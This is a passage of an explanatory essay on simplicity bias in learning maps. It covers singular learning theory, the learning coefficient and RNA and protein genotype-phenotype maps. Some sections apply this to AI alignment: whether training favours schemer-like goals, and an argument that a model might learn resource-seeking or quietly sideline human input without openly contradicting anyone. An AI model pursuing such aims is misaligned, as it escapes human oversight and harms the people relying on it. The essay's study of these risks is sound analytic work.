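They argue that, by default, we should expect an ordinary map to have trouble making some patterns that are easy to describe, because it can't run every possible program. There is no comparable exception for complicated outputs, because a simple map that often produced a particular one would have to create information from nothing.

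Rare simple outputs can be numerous, but together they have little of the total probability. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) showed in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* that outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is about 0.2%. Only unusually simple inputs produce such outputs, and few inputs are that simple. A random input will therefore probably produce an output near the ceiling, even though an output picked at random from all possible outputs may be far below it.

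Alaskandarani and Dingle tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more likely, a task where blind guessing is right half the time. Across four maps, guessing the simpler output was right 78% to 82% of the time when random inputs generated the pair, and 63% to 80% of the time when they picked the pair uniformly from the outputs.

A goal's short description in English is therefore weak evidence that a network is likely to learn it. "Be helpful" is two words, but that does not show that many settings of a network's weights would make the network helpful.

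### A simplicity bias without a likely winner

Simplicity bias is also compatible with great uncertainty about the outcome. In another toy example, functions range in complexity from 0 to 99 bits. There are 2^K functions with K bits of complexity, each with probability 2^−K/100. Every extra bit halves a function's probability, so the one function with 0 bits is about 6 × 10^29 times as likely as any given function with 99 bits.

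But each level has twice as many functions as the one below it, each half as likely, so every level has a total probability of 2^K × 2^−K/100, or 1%. The simplest function therefore gets only 1%, and half the probability goes to functions of 50 bits or more. We can expect a fairly complicated function but can't predict which one.

There are about 1.3 × 10^30 functions, but the effective number of outcomes is about 8 × 10^16 at order 1 and about 5,000 at order 2. By either measure, this distribution is far more concentrated than a uniform one, yet no function has more than a 1% chance of being drawn.

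*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example of this in small networks with random weights, where the total probability was nearly the same at each level of complexity. A slightly weaker or stronger bias would change the distribution a lot. If each extra bit divided a function's probability by 2^0.9 instead of 2, about 97% of the total probability would lie at 50 bits or more. If it divided the probability by 2^1.1, about 97% would lie below 50 bits, and the simplest function would have 6.7%. All three biases favour simpler functions, so knowing that a learner has such a bias doesn't tell us whether its results will be simple.

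### What the training data change

Data can turn this weak preference into near certainty. Suppose that training fixes the answers to m yes-or-no questions, and that one function at level 20 gets them all right. A typical wrong function would get all m right by luck with probability 2^−m, so the wrong functions that survive have a combined probability of about 2^−m. The function at level 20 started with 2^−20/100. Its odds against all the others together are therefore about

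2^(m − 20)/100 to 1

After 20 bits of data, a function at level 20 has about 1% of the remaining probability. It has 56% after 27 bits and 91% after 30. A function at level K passes one half after about K + 7 bits. If the learner picked evenly from all the functions, it would need about 100 bits before any single function reached one half, however simple that function was. A biased learner can therefore generalise from far fewer examples.

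The preference for simplicity matters less once there is enough data to answer a question without it. In *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022) trained a program to sort RNA sequences into 17 shapes, and gave it initial probabilities based only on how simple each shape was. This improved its accuracy with up to about 3,000 training examples, but made no difference with many more.

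The calculation above assumes that wrong functions fit the training data only by luck, but some fit because they agree with the right one on every case that training covers, as "go right" and "get the coin" do in the coin game. If "go right" took 10 fewer bits to describe than "get the coin", it would be 1,024 times as likely before training, and still 1,024 times as likely after a million levels with the coin in its usual place. With a difference of one bit, the odds would stay at two to one. Mingard and colleagues point out that when functions fit the training data perfectly, any differences in their probability after training come from their probabilities before it. In this idealised setting, a single level with the coin elsewhere would rule out "go right".

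The same arithmetic applies to Carlsmith's illustration, in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every alternative. If it takes 100 bits to specify which of those goals a schemer has, and each bit halves the probability, each goal becomes 2^100 times less likely, which exactly cancels the number of goals. Under this bias, adding more arbitrary goals does not by itself make scheming more likely. The outcome depends on whether it takes more bits to make a system scheme, whatever its goal, or to specify the goal its designers intended.

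### Complexity as volume

Real networks have continuous weights, so we have to compare volumes instead of counting settings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory does this. The theory measures the volume of weights that perform close to the best possible, and how fast that volume shrinks as we require performance closer to the best.

If a network has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, its possible settings form a square. Loss measures how badly the network fits the data. If the loss is a² + b², it is zero only when both weights are 0, and about 0.008% of the square has a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is a²b² instead, it is zero whenever either weight is 0, whatever the value of the other. About 5.6% of the square then has a loss below 0.0001, roughly 700 times as much. The idle weights in the 16-setting toy system had a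 similar effect.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume shrinks as we accept only losses closer to the best. If we accept losses within ε of the best, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. For the loss a² + b², λ is 1, and for a²b² it is 1/2. If the data determine all d of a network's weights, λ is d/2, so we can read 2λ as an effective number of weights. A network with a billion weights can have a solution with λ much smaller than half a billion if most of the weights have some freedom to vary. Levine stresses that simplicity in this theory means a small λ, not a small number of weights.

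Consider a learner that follows Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for every setting of the weights, the prior, and updates these probabilities with each data point to get the posterior. A solution with average loss L has its probability multiplied by about e^(−L) for each data point, or e^(−nL) after n of them. Nearby settings keep most of their probability only if their loss is within about 1/n of the solution's own, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ) for the whole neighbourhood, which is e raised to the power of minus

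nL + λ log n

where the logarithm is natural. Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula under certain regularity conditions, with smaller terms that the rough argument misses. The neighbourhood with the lower value has more of the posterior. The cost of a poor fit grows in proportion to n, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm, so a more accurate solution wins eventually.

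"Eventually" can be a long time. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.01 and λ = 50 (corresponding to 100 fully determined weights), and an accurate one has L = 0 and λ = 200 (400 weights). A system would have a loss of 0.01 if, for example, it was certain of the right answer in 459 cases out of 460 and gave the right answer a probability of 1% in the other.

| Data points, n | Simple solution: 0.01n + 50 log n | Accurate solution: 200 log n | More probable |
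|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 355 | 1,382 | simple |
| 15,000 | 631 | 1,923 | simple |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 2,303 | simple |
| 180,000 | 2,405 | 2,420 | simple |
| 200,000 | 2,610 | 2,441 | accurate |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 2,763 | accurate |

The switch comes just above 180,000 data points, where n/log n reaches 150/0.01, or 15,000. The change is abrupt because these figures are exponents. At 180,000 points the simple solution is more than a million times as probable as the accurate one, and at 200,000 the accurate one is more than 10^70 times as probable as the simple one. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes such a switch as a phase transition, like water freezing at a particular temperature. At first, more data increases the simple solution's lead, which peaks when n is about 15,000. The terms left out of the formula could move the switch somewhat.

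If both solutions have zero loss, as "go right" and "get the coin" can in the original coin game, the switch never happens. The odds in favour of the simpler solution are then about n raised to the difference in λ, so they grow with every data point, whereas they stayed fixed in the example with separate levels of complexity. They grow here because continuous weights must be set more precisely as the amount of data grows, and a solution with a larger λ has more weights to set precisely.

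Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect λ with description length. They construct a program that picks a model's weights at random from the prior and then generates data from the model. Random bits might form this program, so it sets a minimum on how often random programs produce a given set of data. The data's code length is therefore at most about nL + λ log n, plus a constant for describing the model. This is only an upper limit, because a quite different program might describe the same data in less space. It does not show that a goal with a short description always has a small λ.

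### The case for a dangerous shortcut

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use this trade-off to argue that good training data may not be enough. Even when the intended behaviour is the single best solution for the data, a simpler, slightly less accurate one can still have most of the posterior if n is too small. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for learners that search for a computer program, where a wrong program with a small λ can be favoured over the correct one on small or moderate amounts of data. The game with chests and keys may be an example, because "collect keys" did nearly as well in training as "open chests".

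Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think human values are especially vulnerable to this bias towards simplicity. Suppose developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that determine exactly how an AI should behave. Following them may require the AI to represent many special cases and fine moral distinctions. A rule of thumb that complies in most training cases could use far fewer effective weights. The researchers add that compressing a trained model could make the problem worse, because developers often give up some accuracy for lower complexity so that the model can run on a phone or a robot.

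They expect some simple solutions to be dangerous as well as crude. Aims such as gaining resources help with a very wide range of goals, so a model may encounter them repeatedly in its data and learn them firmly. In another of their examples, a highly capable AI learns that people make comparatively poor decisions, and it might then sideline human input without openly contradicting anyone.

The argument depends on how closely ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning, which Levine calls a central open question. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights and need not end up where the posterior is highest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede this but cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned to solve regression problems, which involve fitting a line or surface to data. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a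 lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher estimated λ that memorised the training problems. More training steps therefore had an effect like the one the theory predicts for more data points.

That experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the danger. The simple solution there was the one that generalised, and further training led away from it. Whether simplicity helps or harms depends on which solution is simple, and nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of the same large model. A model that predicts human writing may need to represent much of what people value. If so, the thousands of pages would add less complexity than their length suggests, because the model could reuse what it had already learned.

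If the argument is right, developers should care about how often training includes cases where a shortcut fails, and how badly it fails in them. If those cases were ten times rarer in the worked example, the simple solution's loss would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, and the switch would come at about 2.2 million data points instead of about 180,000. The theory also assumes that each data point is independent of the others, which is a problem for applying it to reinforcement learning, where an agent's own actions affect what it encounters. For example, an agent that always runs right will rarely encounter anything to the left.

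## How often each form occurs in biology

The mathematics of simplicity bias does not show how uneven a particular map is, or whether outcomes will still match the map's frequencies when selection is also involved. Biologists have studied both questions most closely in RNA, where they can draw sequences at random, compute the structure each one folds into, and compare the results with the structures found in living things.

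### From sequence to structure

An RNA molecule is a chain of the letters A, C, G and U. It can fold back on itself so that letters in one part bond with letters in another, mostly A with U and C with G. A run of neighbouring pairs forms a stem, and the unpaired letters at its end form a loop. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, which biologists write with a dot for each unpaired letter and matching brackets for each pair. In the structure `...((....))....`, the fourth letter bonds with the eleventh and the fifth with the tenth. Many sequences can form this pattern, since a C–G pair can replace an A–U pair and most of the unpaired letters are fairly free to vary.

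According to *Insertions and deletions in the RNA sequence–structure map*, this has become one of the best-studied maps because secondary structure affects what the molecule does and programs can predict it quickly. Most researchers use ViennaRNA, which looks for the pattern with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one. A related program correctly predicted about 73% of the pairs in a collection of known structures up to 700 letters long, and such programs usually do better on shorter chains. They typically miss pseudoknots, in which letters in a loop pair with letters outside its stem.

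### The spread between common and rare structures

There are about 10^12 RNA sequences of length 20, few enough for a computer to fold them all. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, report that about a third of these sequences form no pairs and the rest fold into 11,218 different structures. The most common 5% of structures account for 58% of all sequences, and the most common structure has about 10 billion times as many sequences as the rarest. At length 100 there are about 10^60 sequences, too many to fold, but researchers estimate that the most common structure has more than 10^50 times as many sequences as the rarest.

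Letters that do not affect the structure are like network weights that do not affect the output. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* describes a toy map in which each letter is 0 or 1. In this map, a phenotype that depends on 33 fewer letters than another has 2^33, or more than 8 billion, times as many genotypes. The pattern is less exact in RNA, but structures with more stems tend to have fewer genotypes.

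There are about 7 × 10^75 possible sequences of length 126, too many to fold them all, but a small sample is enough to learn a lot about the map. Dingle, Schaper and Louis folded random sequences and used another program to estimate the size of each structure's neutral set. The typical size was about 10^51.5, and most of the structures they found were fairly close to it, so ten random sequences are enough to estimate the exponent to within about 1.3%. Dividing the total number of sequences by the typical size gives an effective number of roughly 10^24 structures.

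That is only about one or two in a million of the structures possible at that length, but still far too many for any single structure to be likely. Lengthening the chain increases both the bias and the effective number of structures.

### Comparing natural RNA with random RNA

If we knew nothing about the effects of selection, we could guess what natural RNA looks like by folding random sequences (sampling genotypes) or by picking evenly from a list of possible structures (sampling phenotypes). The two methods give different results because the map from sequences to structures is biased. For RNA of length 55, random sequences usually have three or four stems, while structures picked from the list have about ten on average.

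In a 2015 study, Dingle and colleagues found that natural RNA closely matches the random sequences in the number of stems, the size of neutral sets and the share of mutations that leave the structure unchanged. Stem counts from 214 structures that other researchers had determined by experiment also matched, so errors in the folding program are unlikely to explain the result.

That study could compare only general properties, because most full structures of any length appear at most once in the databases. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) grouped structures into broader shapes so that they could compare how often individual forms occur. The method they used has five levels of detail. The broadest level ignores the lengths of stems and loops and records only how the stems are arranged, such as two side by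 side or three branching from a fourth.

The researchers generated five million random sequences at each of the two shortest lengths they studied and one million at each of the others. They took all the natural non-coding RNA sequences of the same lengths from the RNAcentral database and removed duplicates, which left 14,318 sequences at length 126. Non-coding RNA functions directly instead of carrying instructions for a protein. The researchers folded both sets with the same program, grouped the results by shape and compared how often each shape appeared.

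| Length | Shapes in nature | Possible shapes (rough estimate) | Natural shapes found at random | Correlation of log frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 10^4 | 18 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 63 | 10^7 | 63 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 16 | 10^6 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 25 | 10^8 | 24 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 35 | 10^9 | 35 | 0.95 |
| 126 | 68 | 10^12 | 68 | 0.92 |

The first two rows use a finer level of detail than the rest. In all, random sampling found 224 of the 225 natural shapes, and a thousand to a million sequences were enough to find essentially all of them at each length. At length 126, a million sequences can produce at most a million different shapes. If the 68 natural shapes at that length were a random draw from 10^12 equally likely shapes, we would expect the sample to contain, on average, fewer than 0.0001 of the 68.

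The estimate of 10^12 may be too high, because it counts patterns that obey basic geometric rules, and some of these may not be the preferred fold of any sequence. But the contrast would remain even after a large correction. If only one pattern in a thousand were achievable, and all achievable patterns were equally likely, a million random sequences would still be expected to include less than a tenth of one shape.

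Shapes that were common among random sequences were also common in nature (last column), and the relationship held over several orders of magnitude. Because the correlation is between the logarithms of the frequencies, an individual shape can be several times more or less common than predicted.

These results help answer the botanist Frank Salisbury's old objection that useful molecules are too rare among the possible sequences for evolution to find. If a few thousand to a million random sequences contain essentially every basic shape that natural RNA uses, evolution can find those shapes despite the vast number of other sequences. Finding a sequence that also does a particular job is harder, because its function depends on some of the individual letters as well as the shape.

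### How much the match depends on the data

Natural structures are easier to find at random when they are grouped into broad shapes. For length 55, finding them takes about 10,000 random sequences at the broadest of five levels of grouping and about 10 million at the most detailed, out of 10^33 possible sequences. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) also compared full, ungrouped structures at length 30, where enough of them recur in a database. The correlation between frequencies in random samples and in the database was 0.71, compared with 0.92 for broad shapes at length 100. Random sampling is therefore informative about exact structures too, but less accurate.

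The evidence is also weaker for long molecules. In *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns*, Ghaddar and Dingle (2023) folded 30,000 random sequences at each of four lengths. The correlation fell from 0.94 at length 100 to 0.89 at 200, 0.79 at 300 and 0.44 at 400. They attribute the drop at 400 to noise, because the number of possible shapes grows so fast with length that most appear too rarely to measure their frequency well. At length 400, their sample still contained 47% of the natural shapes, even though an estimated 10^45 shapes are possible.

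The RNAcentral database isn't a random sample of nature, either. One shape at length 70 was clearly more common there than predicted from random sequences. This shape includes the cloverleaf of transfer RNA, which carries amino acids to where cells build proteins. Dingle and colleagues think it is overrepresented because scientists have taken a special interest in it. It might also be common because all known life relies on transfer RNA, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the frequencies alone. Many other entries are related to one another, so the 14,318 different sequences are not 14,318 independent results of evolution.

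The researchers repeated the comparison with Rfam, a database that infers structures by aligning related sequences instead of folding each one, and got similar results. They also argue that it would be strange if human biases in collecting RNA reproduced the frequencies found by folding random sequences. This is a good argument against a large distortion overall, but the frequencies of particular shapes could still be wrong.

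### What selection may still be doing

The study measured how often shapes occur but did not directly measure how well each would serve an organism, so it does not show that selection has no effect on RNA. Biologists have good evidence that shape affects function, and the 2015 study found the same match in molecules chosen because their structure is known to be important. It is therefore unlikely that the match occurs only because shape does not matter to fitness.

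Dingle and colleagues suggest instead that many shapes are good enough. Evolution finds a common one first, and selection then improves the sequence without greatly changing the shape. This fits the population simulations in *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014), where the time a structure took to appear was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency among random sequences.

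The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself, may be an example of this bias. It occurs in all the main branches of life, and it emerged repeatedly when experimenters selected random RNA for the ability to cut itself. At a length of 55 nucleotides, it has three stems, and its neutral set (the sequences that fold into the same structure) is about as large as those of typical random sequences. Selection explains why the molecule cuts itself, but perhaps not why it has three stems instead of ten. As with a trained system, several solutions may meet the requirement, but the map from sequence to structure makes one much easier to reach. Nobody has shown that a ten-stem version would work as well, though, so the three-stem form may have other advantages.

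Ghaddar and Dingle raise the possibility that some common shapes are also fitter. Structures with large neutral sets tend to withstand mutations better, which may benefit the organism. In that case selection and the map would both make the same shapes common, and a high correlation would not show how much each contributed. They think selection is unlikely to have adjusted the folding rules to make useful shapes common, because those rules come mainly from chemistry and physics.

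Natural RNA molecules have slightly more bonds than random ones in the 2015 study, which suggests that selection has favoured stability. Ghaddar and Dingle trained a program to tell the two apart using only counts of bonds, stems, loops, bulges and junctions. Given one natural and one random molecule of length 1,000, it would score the natural one higher about 86% of the time, compared with 72% at length 100.

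The claim that the map makes almost all possible shapes too rare for evolution to find is hard to dispute when frequencies differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. The claim that it also influences which of the findable shapes become common needs more evidence, because their frequencies differ by only four or five orders of magnitude and selection might override these differences more easily. The correlations suggest that it usually has not, but they average over molecules with many different functions. Selection could strongly favour different shapes for different functions, and these preferences could partly cancel out in the average. The overall frequencies would then be a poor guide to the shape that evolves for any particular function.

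### Symmetric proteins and other maps

Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, list phenotype bias among the properties that genotype-phenotype maps generally share. Proteins provide the best comparison with nature outside RNA. Many proteins work only after joining into a complex with copies of themselves or with different proteins. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 such complexes from a public database and found that those with six parts were far more symmetric than a list of all possible six-part arrangements would suggest. A symmetric complex can reuse the same kind of contact between its parts, so fewer kinds have to evolve.

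Symmetry might also make proteins work better, so the researchers turned to a model where they could control fitness. In the model, a genotype specifies square tiles and which of their sides stick together, and the tiles assemble into a flat shape called a polyomino. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles, and the researchers gave them all the same fitness, so selection for symmetry could not affect the results. The 17 most symmetric shapes still made up about 30% of the outcomes of simulated evolution, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

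Real protein complexes also became rarer as their complexity increased, in much the same way as the polyominoes did. Johnston and colleagues concede that such a close match between proteins and square tiles is probably partly luck. The model shows that bias can produce a strong preference for symmetry without selection, but it does not rule out a role for selection in real proteins.

They found a similar pattern in a model of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast. The model has 60 equations with 156 adjustable values, and each set of values produces a curve showing how the amount of one protein complex rises and falls. Among five million random sets, the natural curve was both the most common and the simplest. This is weaker evidence than the RNA comparison because the researchers sampled near the natural values, multiplying each by a number between 0.25 and 2, and we would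 expect the natural curve to be relatively common there.

### When one genotype has several phenotypes

The RNA results assume that each sequence has one structure, but a real RNA molecule moves between several folds and spends more time in the more stable ones. A single genotype can also produce different forms of an organism. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of persister cells, a small fraction of genetically identical bacteria that become dormant by chance and can survive antibiotics.

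García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin (2023), in *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*, allow for this by giving each sequence a probability for every structure it can form. If P(p|g) is the probability that genotype g produces phenotype p, and there are N genotypes, the frequency of p is

f(p) = (1/N) Σ P(p|g)

where the sum covers all the genotypes. If there were only three sequences, and they formed a structure 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, its frequency would be 50%. *Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map* (2026) uses the word "penetrance" for P(p|g), and models how it evolves.

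Bias often remains after this change. In *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*, Martin (2026) found that frequencies still differed by several orders of magnitude in RNA and polyominoes. The differences were smaller in lattice proteins, a simplified model in which a chain of water-attracting and water-repelling units folds on a grid. In about 62% of these chains, two or more folds tie for the lowest energy, so no single fold can have more than half the probability.

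Martin also built an artificial map to find out what bias requires. In each genotype g, each phenotype p has an energy G, which is the sum of contributions from the genotype's letters. The probability P(p|g) is proportional to e^(−G/T), where T controls how random the outcome is. If one phenotype's energy is 2 units lower than another's, it is about 55 times as likely when T is 0.5 but only about 1.2 times as likely when T is 10. As T grows without limit, all phenotypes become equally likely in every genotype and the bias disappears.

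At low T, this map had strong bias even though Martin drew the letters' contributions at random. Phenotypes with larger contributions could reach lower energies, and the exponential formula turned moderate differences in energy into large differences in probability. Two other steep formulas had a similar effect, but a nearly linear one gave much weaker bias. Giving all the phenotypes contributions of the same overall size also removed much of the bias. Strong bias therefore doesn't depend on any special feature of RNA, but it does require something in the map that amplifies small differences.

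### How far the pattern extends beyond molecules

Most of the evidence for larger features of organisms comes from models of development. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Malone and others, which used a computer model of leaf growth and found that a bias towards simpler leaf shapes could explain trends across the evolutionary tree even without selection. Johnston and colleagues cite work on teeth and leaves in which mutations were more likely to simplify a shape than to make it more complex.

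Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a related prediction in several models. They predicted that a mutation would produce a new form less often when it took more information to describe that form given the old one. This held for 92% of starting shapes in a model of ringed seals' teeth, but only 49% in lattice proteins and 39% in polyominoes. The researchers did not compare the tooth model's results with the frequencies of tooth shapes in nature.

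Some traits may have little bias of this kind. Johnston and colleagues suggest that when many genes affect a trait, variation may be more even in all directions. Height and eye colour also have no pattern that a program could compress, so a theory based on the complexity of shapes does not apply to them.

History can also matter more in whole organisms than in RNA. Land vertebrates typically have limbs built on a five-digit plan, probably because a developmental pathway became fixed in a shared ancestor. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues think that a rerun of evolution might produce a different number of digits but would produce much the same RNA shapes, because the folding rules would be the same. Nobody has yet compared how often forms of limbs, teeth or leaves occur in nature with how often random genotypes produce them, as has been done for RNA.

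## Neutral drift and the order in which variants arise

Folding random sequences shows which structures are common, but an evolving population starts from the genotypes it already has and changes them a little at a time, while selection removes many of the changes. Whether a biased map still affects the outcome depends on how populations move among equally fit genotypes and how long they take to reach a new structure.

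### Kimura's neutral theory

In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most genetic differences within and between species have no effect on survival or reproduction. *Half a Century of Controversy* traces the theory to the observations that members of a species vary a great deal genetically and that proteins change at a roughly constant rate. *Molecular Population Genetics* explains that if selection had maintained all this variation or driven all these changes, implausibly many individuals would have had to die or fail to reproduce. Kimura instead attributed most of the changes to genetic drift, which is chance differences in how many offspring individuals leave.

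Drift would produce a constant rate because the size of the population cancels out. Suppose each of N individuals has one copy of every gene, and u new neutral mutations arise per individual in each generation. The population then gains N × u neutral mutations per generation. None has an advantage, so each has a probability of 1/N of eventually spreading to everyone. Multiplying the two gives a rate of u.

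Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta extended the theory to mutations that are slightly harmful. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* explains that the effectiveness of selection depends on the balance between a mutation's effect on fitness and the strength of drift. Drift dominates when the effect is smaller than roughly 1/N, where N is the population size. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1% is therefore almost neutral in a population of 100 but not in one of 100,000.

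Biologists still disagree about how much molecular change is neutral. The argument from biased maps requires only that many mutations leave the phenotype unchanged, not that Kimura's full theory is correct. RNA meets this requirement, because many mutations in an RNA sequence leave its structure unchanged.

### Even over genotypes, uneven over phenotypes

The toy system with four weights shows how drift can be random in genotype but biased in phenotype. Suppose a small population has behaviour A (running right), every other behaviour is fatal, and each mutation flips one weight. Flips that preserve A sometimes spread by chance, and those that change it die out. In the long run, the population spends equal time at each of the 12 settings that produce A.

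Those 12 settings have 48 possible flips in total. Forty preserve A, four lead to B, two lead to C and two lead to D. B therefore arises twice as often as either C or D, just as it does when we pick settings at random. The drift favours none of A's settings, but it still produces some new behaviours more often than others.

In real maps the match is only approximate. Schaper and Louis define φ as the probability that a mutation produces a particular new phenotype, averaged over all the genotypes in the current neutral set. They calculated φ for mutations away from one common RNA structure of 20 letters, using a connected set of about 460 million sequences that fold into it. For structures that a single mutation could reach from this set, φ was roughly proportional to how common the structure is among random sequences, with a lot of scatter. No single mutation from the set could reach 2,580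 of the 11,219 structures, even though some of these are common overall.

Martin and colleagues tested the idea over a longer period with biomorphs, branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins invented for his book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of a figure's lines, and a ninth sets how many times it branches. Figures with few branchings leave some genes unused, and each unused gene can take any of seven values without changing the figure. The researchers found that about 46 million genotypes produce about 9.8 million distinguishable figures. Some figures have around 100,000 genotypes each, but about 9 million have only two.

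In a simulation of 2,000 biomorphs over 100,000 generations, every figure was equally fit. One common figure appeared in about seven individuals per generation, a less common one appeared once every 28 generations, and a rare one appeared twice in the whole run. Across all the figures, the rate at which each one appeared closely followed the size of its neutral set, the set of genotypes that produce it.

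### Large populations and tolerance of mutations

Drift visits every genotype in a neutral set equally often only if mutations are rare enough for the population to share one genotype most of the time. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999) showed that large, frequently mutating populations move towards genotypes that tolerate mutations. An individual whose genotype has few neutral neighbours (genotypes one mutation away with the same phenotype) loses more of its offspring to harmful mutations, so the descendants of individuals with more neutral neighbours gradually outnumber its own.

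In the toy system, the four settings where a and b are both 0 keep behaviour A after any single flip, while the other eight settings that produce A keep it after only three of the four possible flips. A small population spends a third of its time at the four safest settings. In a very large population, the theory predicts that about 41% of the individuals with behaviour A are at those settings at any moment.

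The general rule uses a table with a row and a column for every genotype in the neutral set. An entry is 1 if a single mutation connects the two genotypes and 0 otherwise. The average number of neutral neighbours in a large population equals the table's largest eigenvalue, which depends only on which genotypes are connected. For the toy system it is 2 + √2, or about 3.41, compared with a plain average of 3.33 over the 12 settings.

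Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the rule on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences of length 18, all with the same structure. Each sequence has 54 single-letter mutants, of which 12.0 are neutral on average. The theory predicted that this average would be 15.7 in a large population. Simulated populations that produced at least about 500 mutants per generation reached 15.7 wherever they started. Populations that produced far fewer than one mutant per generation should stay at 12.0.

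Experiments on a real protein fit the theory too. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) counted a gene as functional if it gave at least 75% of the original gene's activity. It estimated that about 51% of single-letter changes would be neutral in a large population, more than the average for the network.

Tolerance of mutations makes new phenotypes rarer in general, but it doesn't necessarily change their relative frequencies. In the toy system, B still arises twice as often as C.

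### How long a new form takes to appear

Schaper and Louis calculated waiting times with the Wright–Fisher model, a standard description of a population of fixed size N. For each generation, the model draws N parents at random from the previous one. Fitter individuals are more likely to be drawn, and the same individual can be drawn more than once. Each draw produces one offspring, and each of the L letters in the offspring's genotype mutates with probability μ.

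If mutations are rare, a generation contains about N × L × μ new mutants. A fraction φ of them has the phenotype of interest, so the expected number of new individuals with that phenotype is NLμφ per generation. The probability that none has appeared after t generations is about e^(−NLμφt). This falls to one half at the median discovery time,

T ≈ ln 2 / (NLμφ)

With NLμ = 2, T is about 35 generations for a phenotype with φ = 0.01 and about 35 million generations for one with φ = 10^(−8). The timing in any one population still varies by chance, and the more common phenotype has a one in four chance of not having appeared after 70 generations. But the probability that the rarer phenotype appears first is only about one in a million.

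The formula assumes that the population's mutants are a fair sample of those possible from the whole neutral set. This fails in a large population with rare mutations, because nearly every individual has the same genotype and the same few mutants keep arising. The population has to drift to another genotype before it can produce different ones. The average number of neutral neighbours, which might be about 30 for a 20-letter sequence, then replaces N in the formula, so adding more identical individuals no longer shortens the wait.

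Populations with NLμ near 2 fall between these extremes. In one simulation with NLμ = 1.2, discovery took about ten times as long as the simple formula predicts, except for the most common phenotypes. But T was still inversely proportional to φ, so rare phenotypes still took much longer to discover than common ones.

For the 20-letter RNA structure, Schaper and Louis simulated a population of 100 for two billion generations. The most accessible new structures typically appeared within about 1,000 generations. More than 42% of the structures one mutation away from the neutral set had still not appeared by the end, and they estimated that finding them all would take over 10^13 generations. At 20 minutes per generation, about as fast as bacteria can divide, that is nearly 400 million years. An environment may therefore change before the structure that would be fittest in it has appeared.

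### When a less fit form takes over

To see whether these delays could change the result of selection, Schaper and Louis simulated 1,000 RNA molecules of length 12 that could evolve either of two fitter structures. Mutations produced the common one with φ = 0.067 and the rare one with φ = 0.0015. The common structure was 0.2% fitter than the starting structure, and the rare one was at least as fit as the common one. No single mutation led from one to the other.

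The common structure usually took over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper and Louis call this "the arrival of the frequent". The rare structure's fitness had no effect on when it first appeared. Common structures also tend to arrive in bursts, since a population that stays for a while on a genotype next to a common structure will produce that structure repeatedly. If one copy dies out by chance, another soon appears.

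Martin and colleagues repeated the test with 500 biomorphs and two improved figures, one about 50 times as likely as the other to arise by mutation. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of fitness advantages. In every combination, the rarer, fitter figure seldom appeared before the common one had taken over. It did slightly better when the common figure had only a small advantage, because the common figure then spread more slowly.

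Selection was still essential because it removed the many figures that were worse than the starting one, so every run ended in an improvement. But the map strongly influenced which of the two better figures won, so bias in the map can matter even when the alternatives differ in fitness.

Something similar could happen in training. An agent that starts collecting keys early might earn so much reward that it has little to gain from learning to open chests for their own sake. But gradient descent does not depend on the right mutation arising by chance, so we can't use the formula for T to calculate how long a network takes to learn a goal.

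Both simulations were designed to make the effect visible. Each had only two possible improvements, with no direct route between them, and ended when one took over the population. They show that a common form can beat a fitter one, but not how often this happens in nature. Martin and colleagues also point out that most of the figures Dawkins chose to illustrate are complex, with neutral sets of about two genotypes. There is hardly any bias among those figures.

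### How the present form affects the next

Over a long period without selection, biomorphs appear in proportion to their overall frequency. But the next biomorph depends heavily on the present one, because a single mutation can reach very few others. Even a biomorph with an unusually large number of neighbours had only 261, which left about 99.997% of all biomorphs more than one mutation away.

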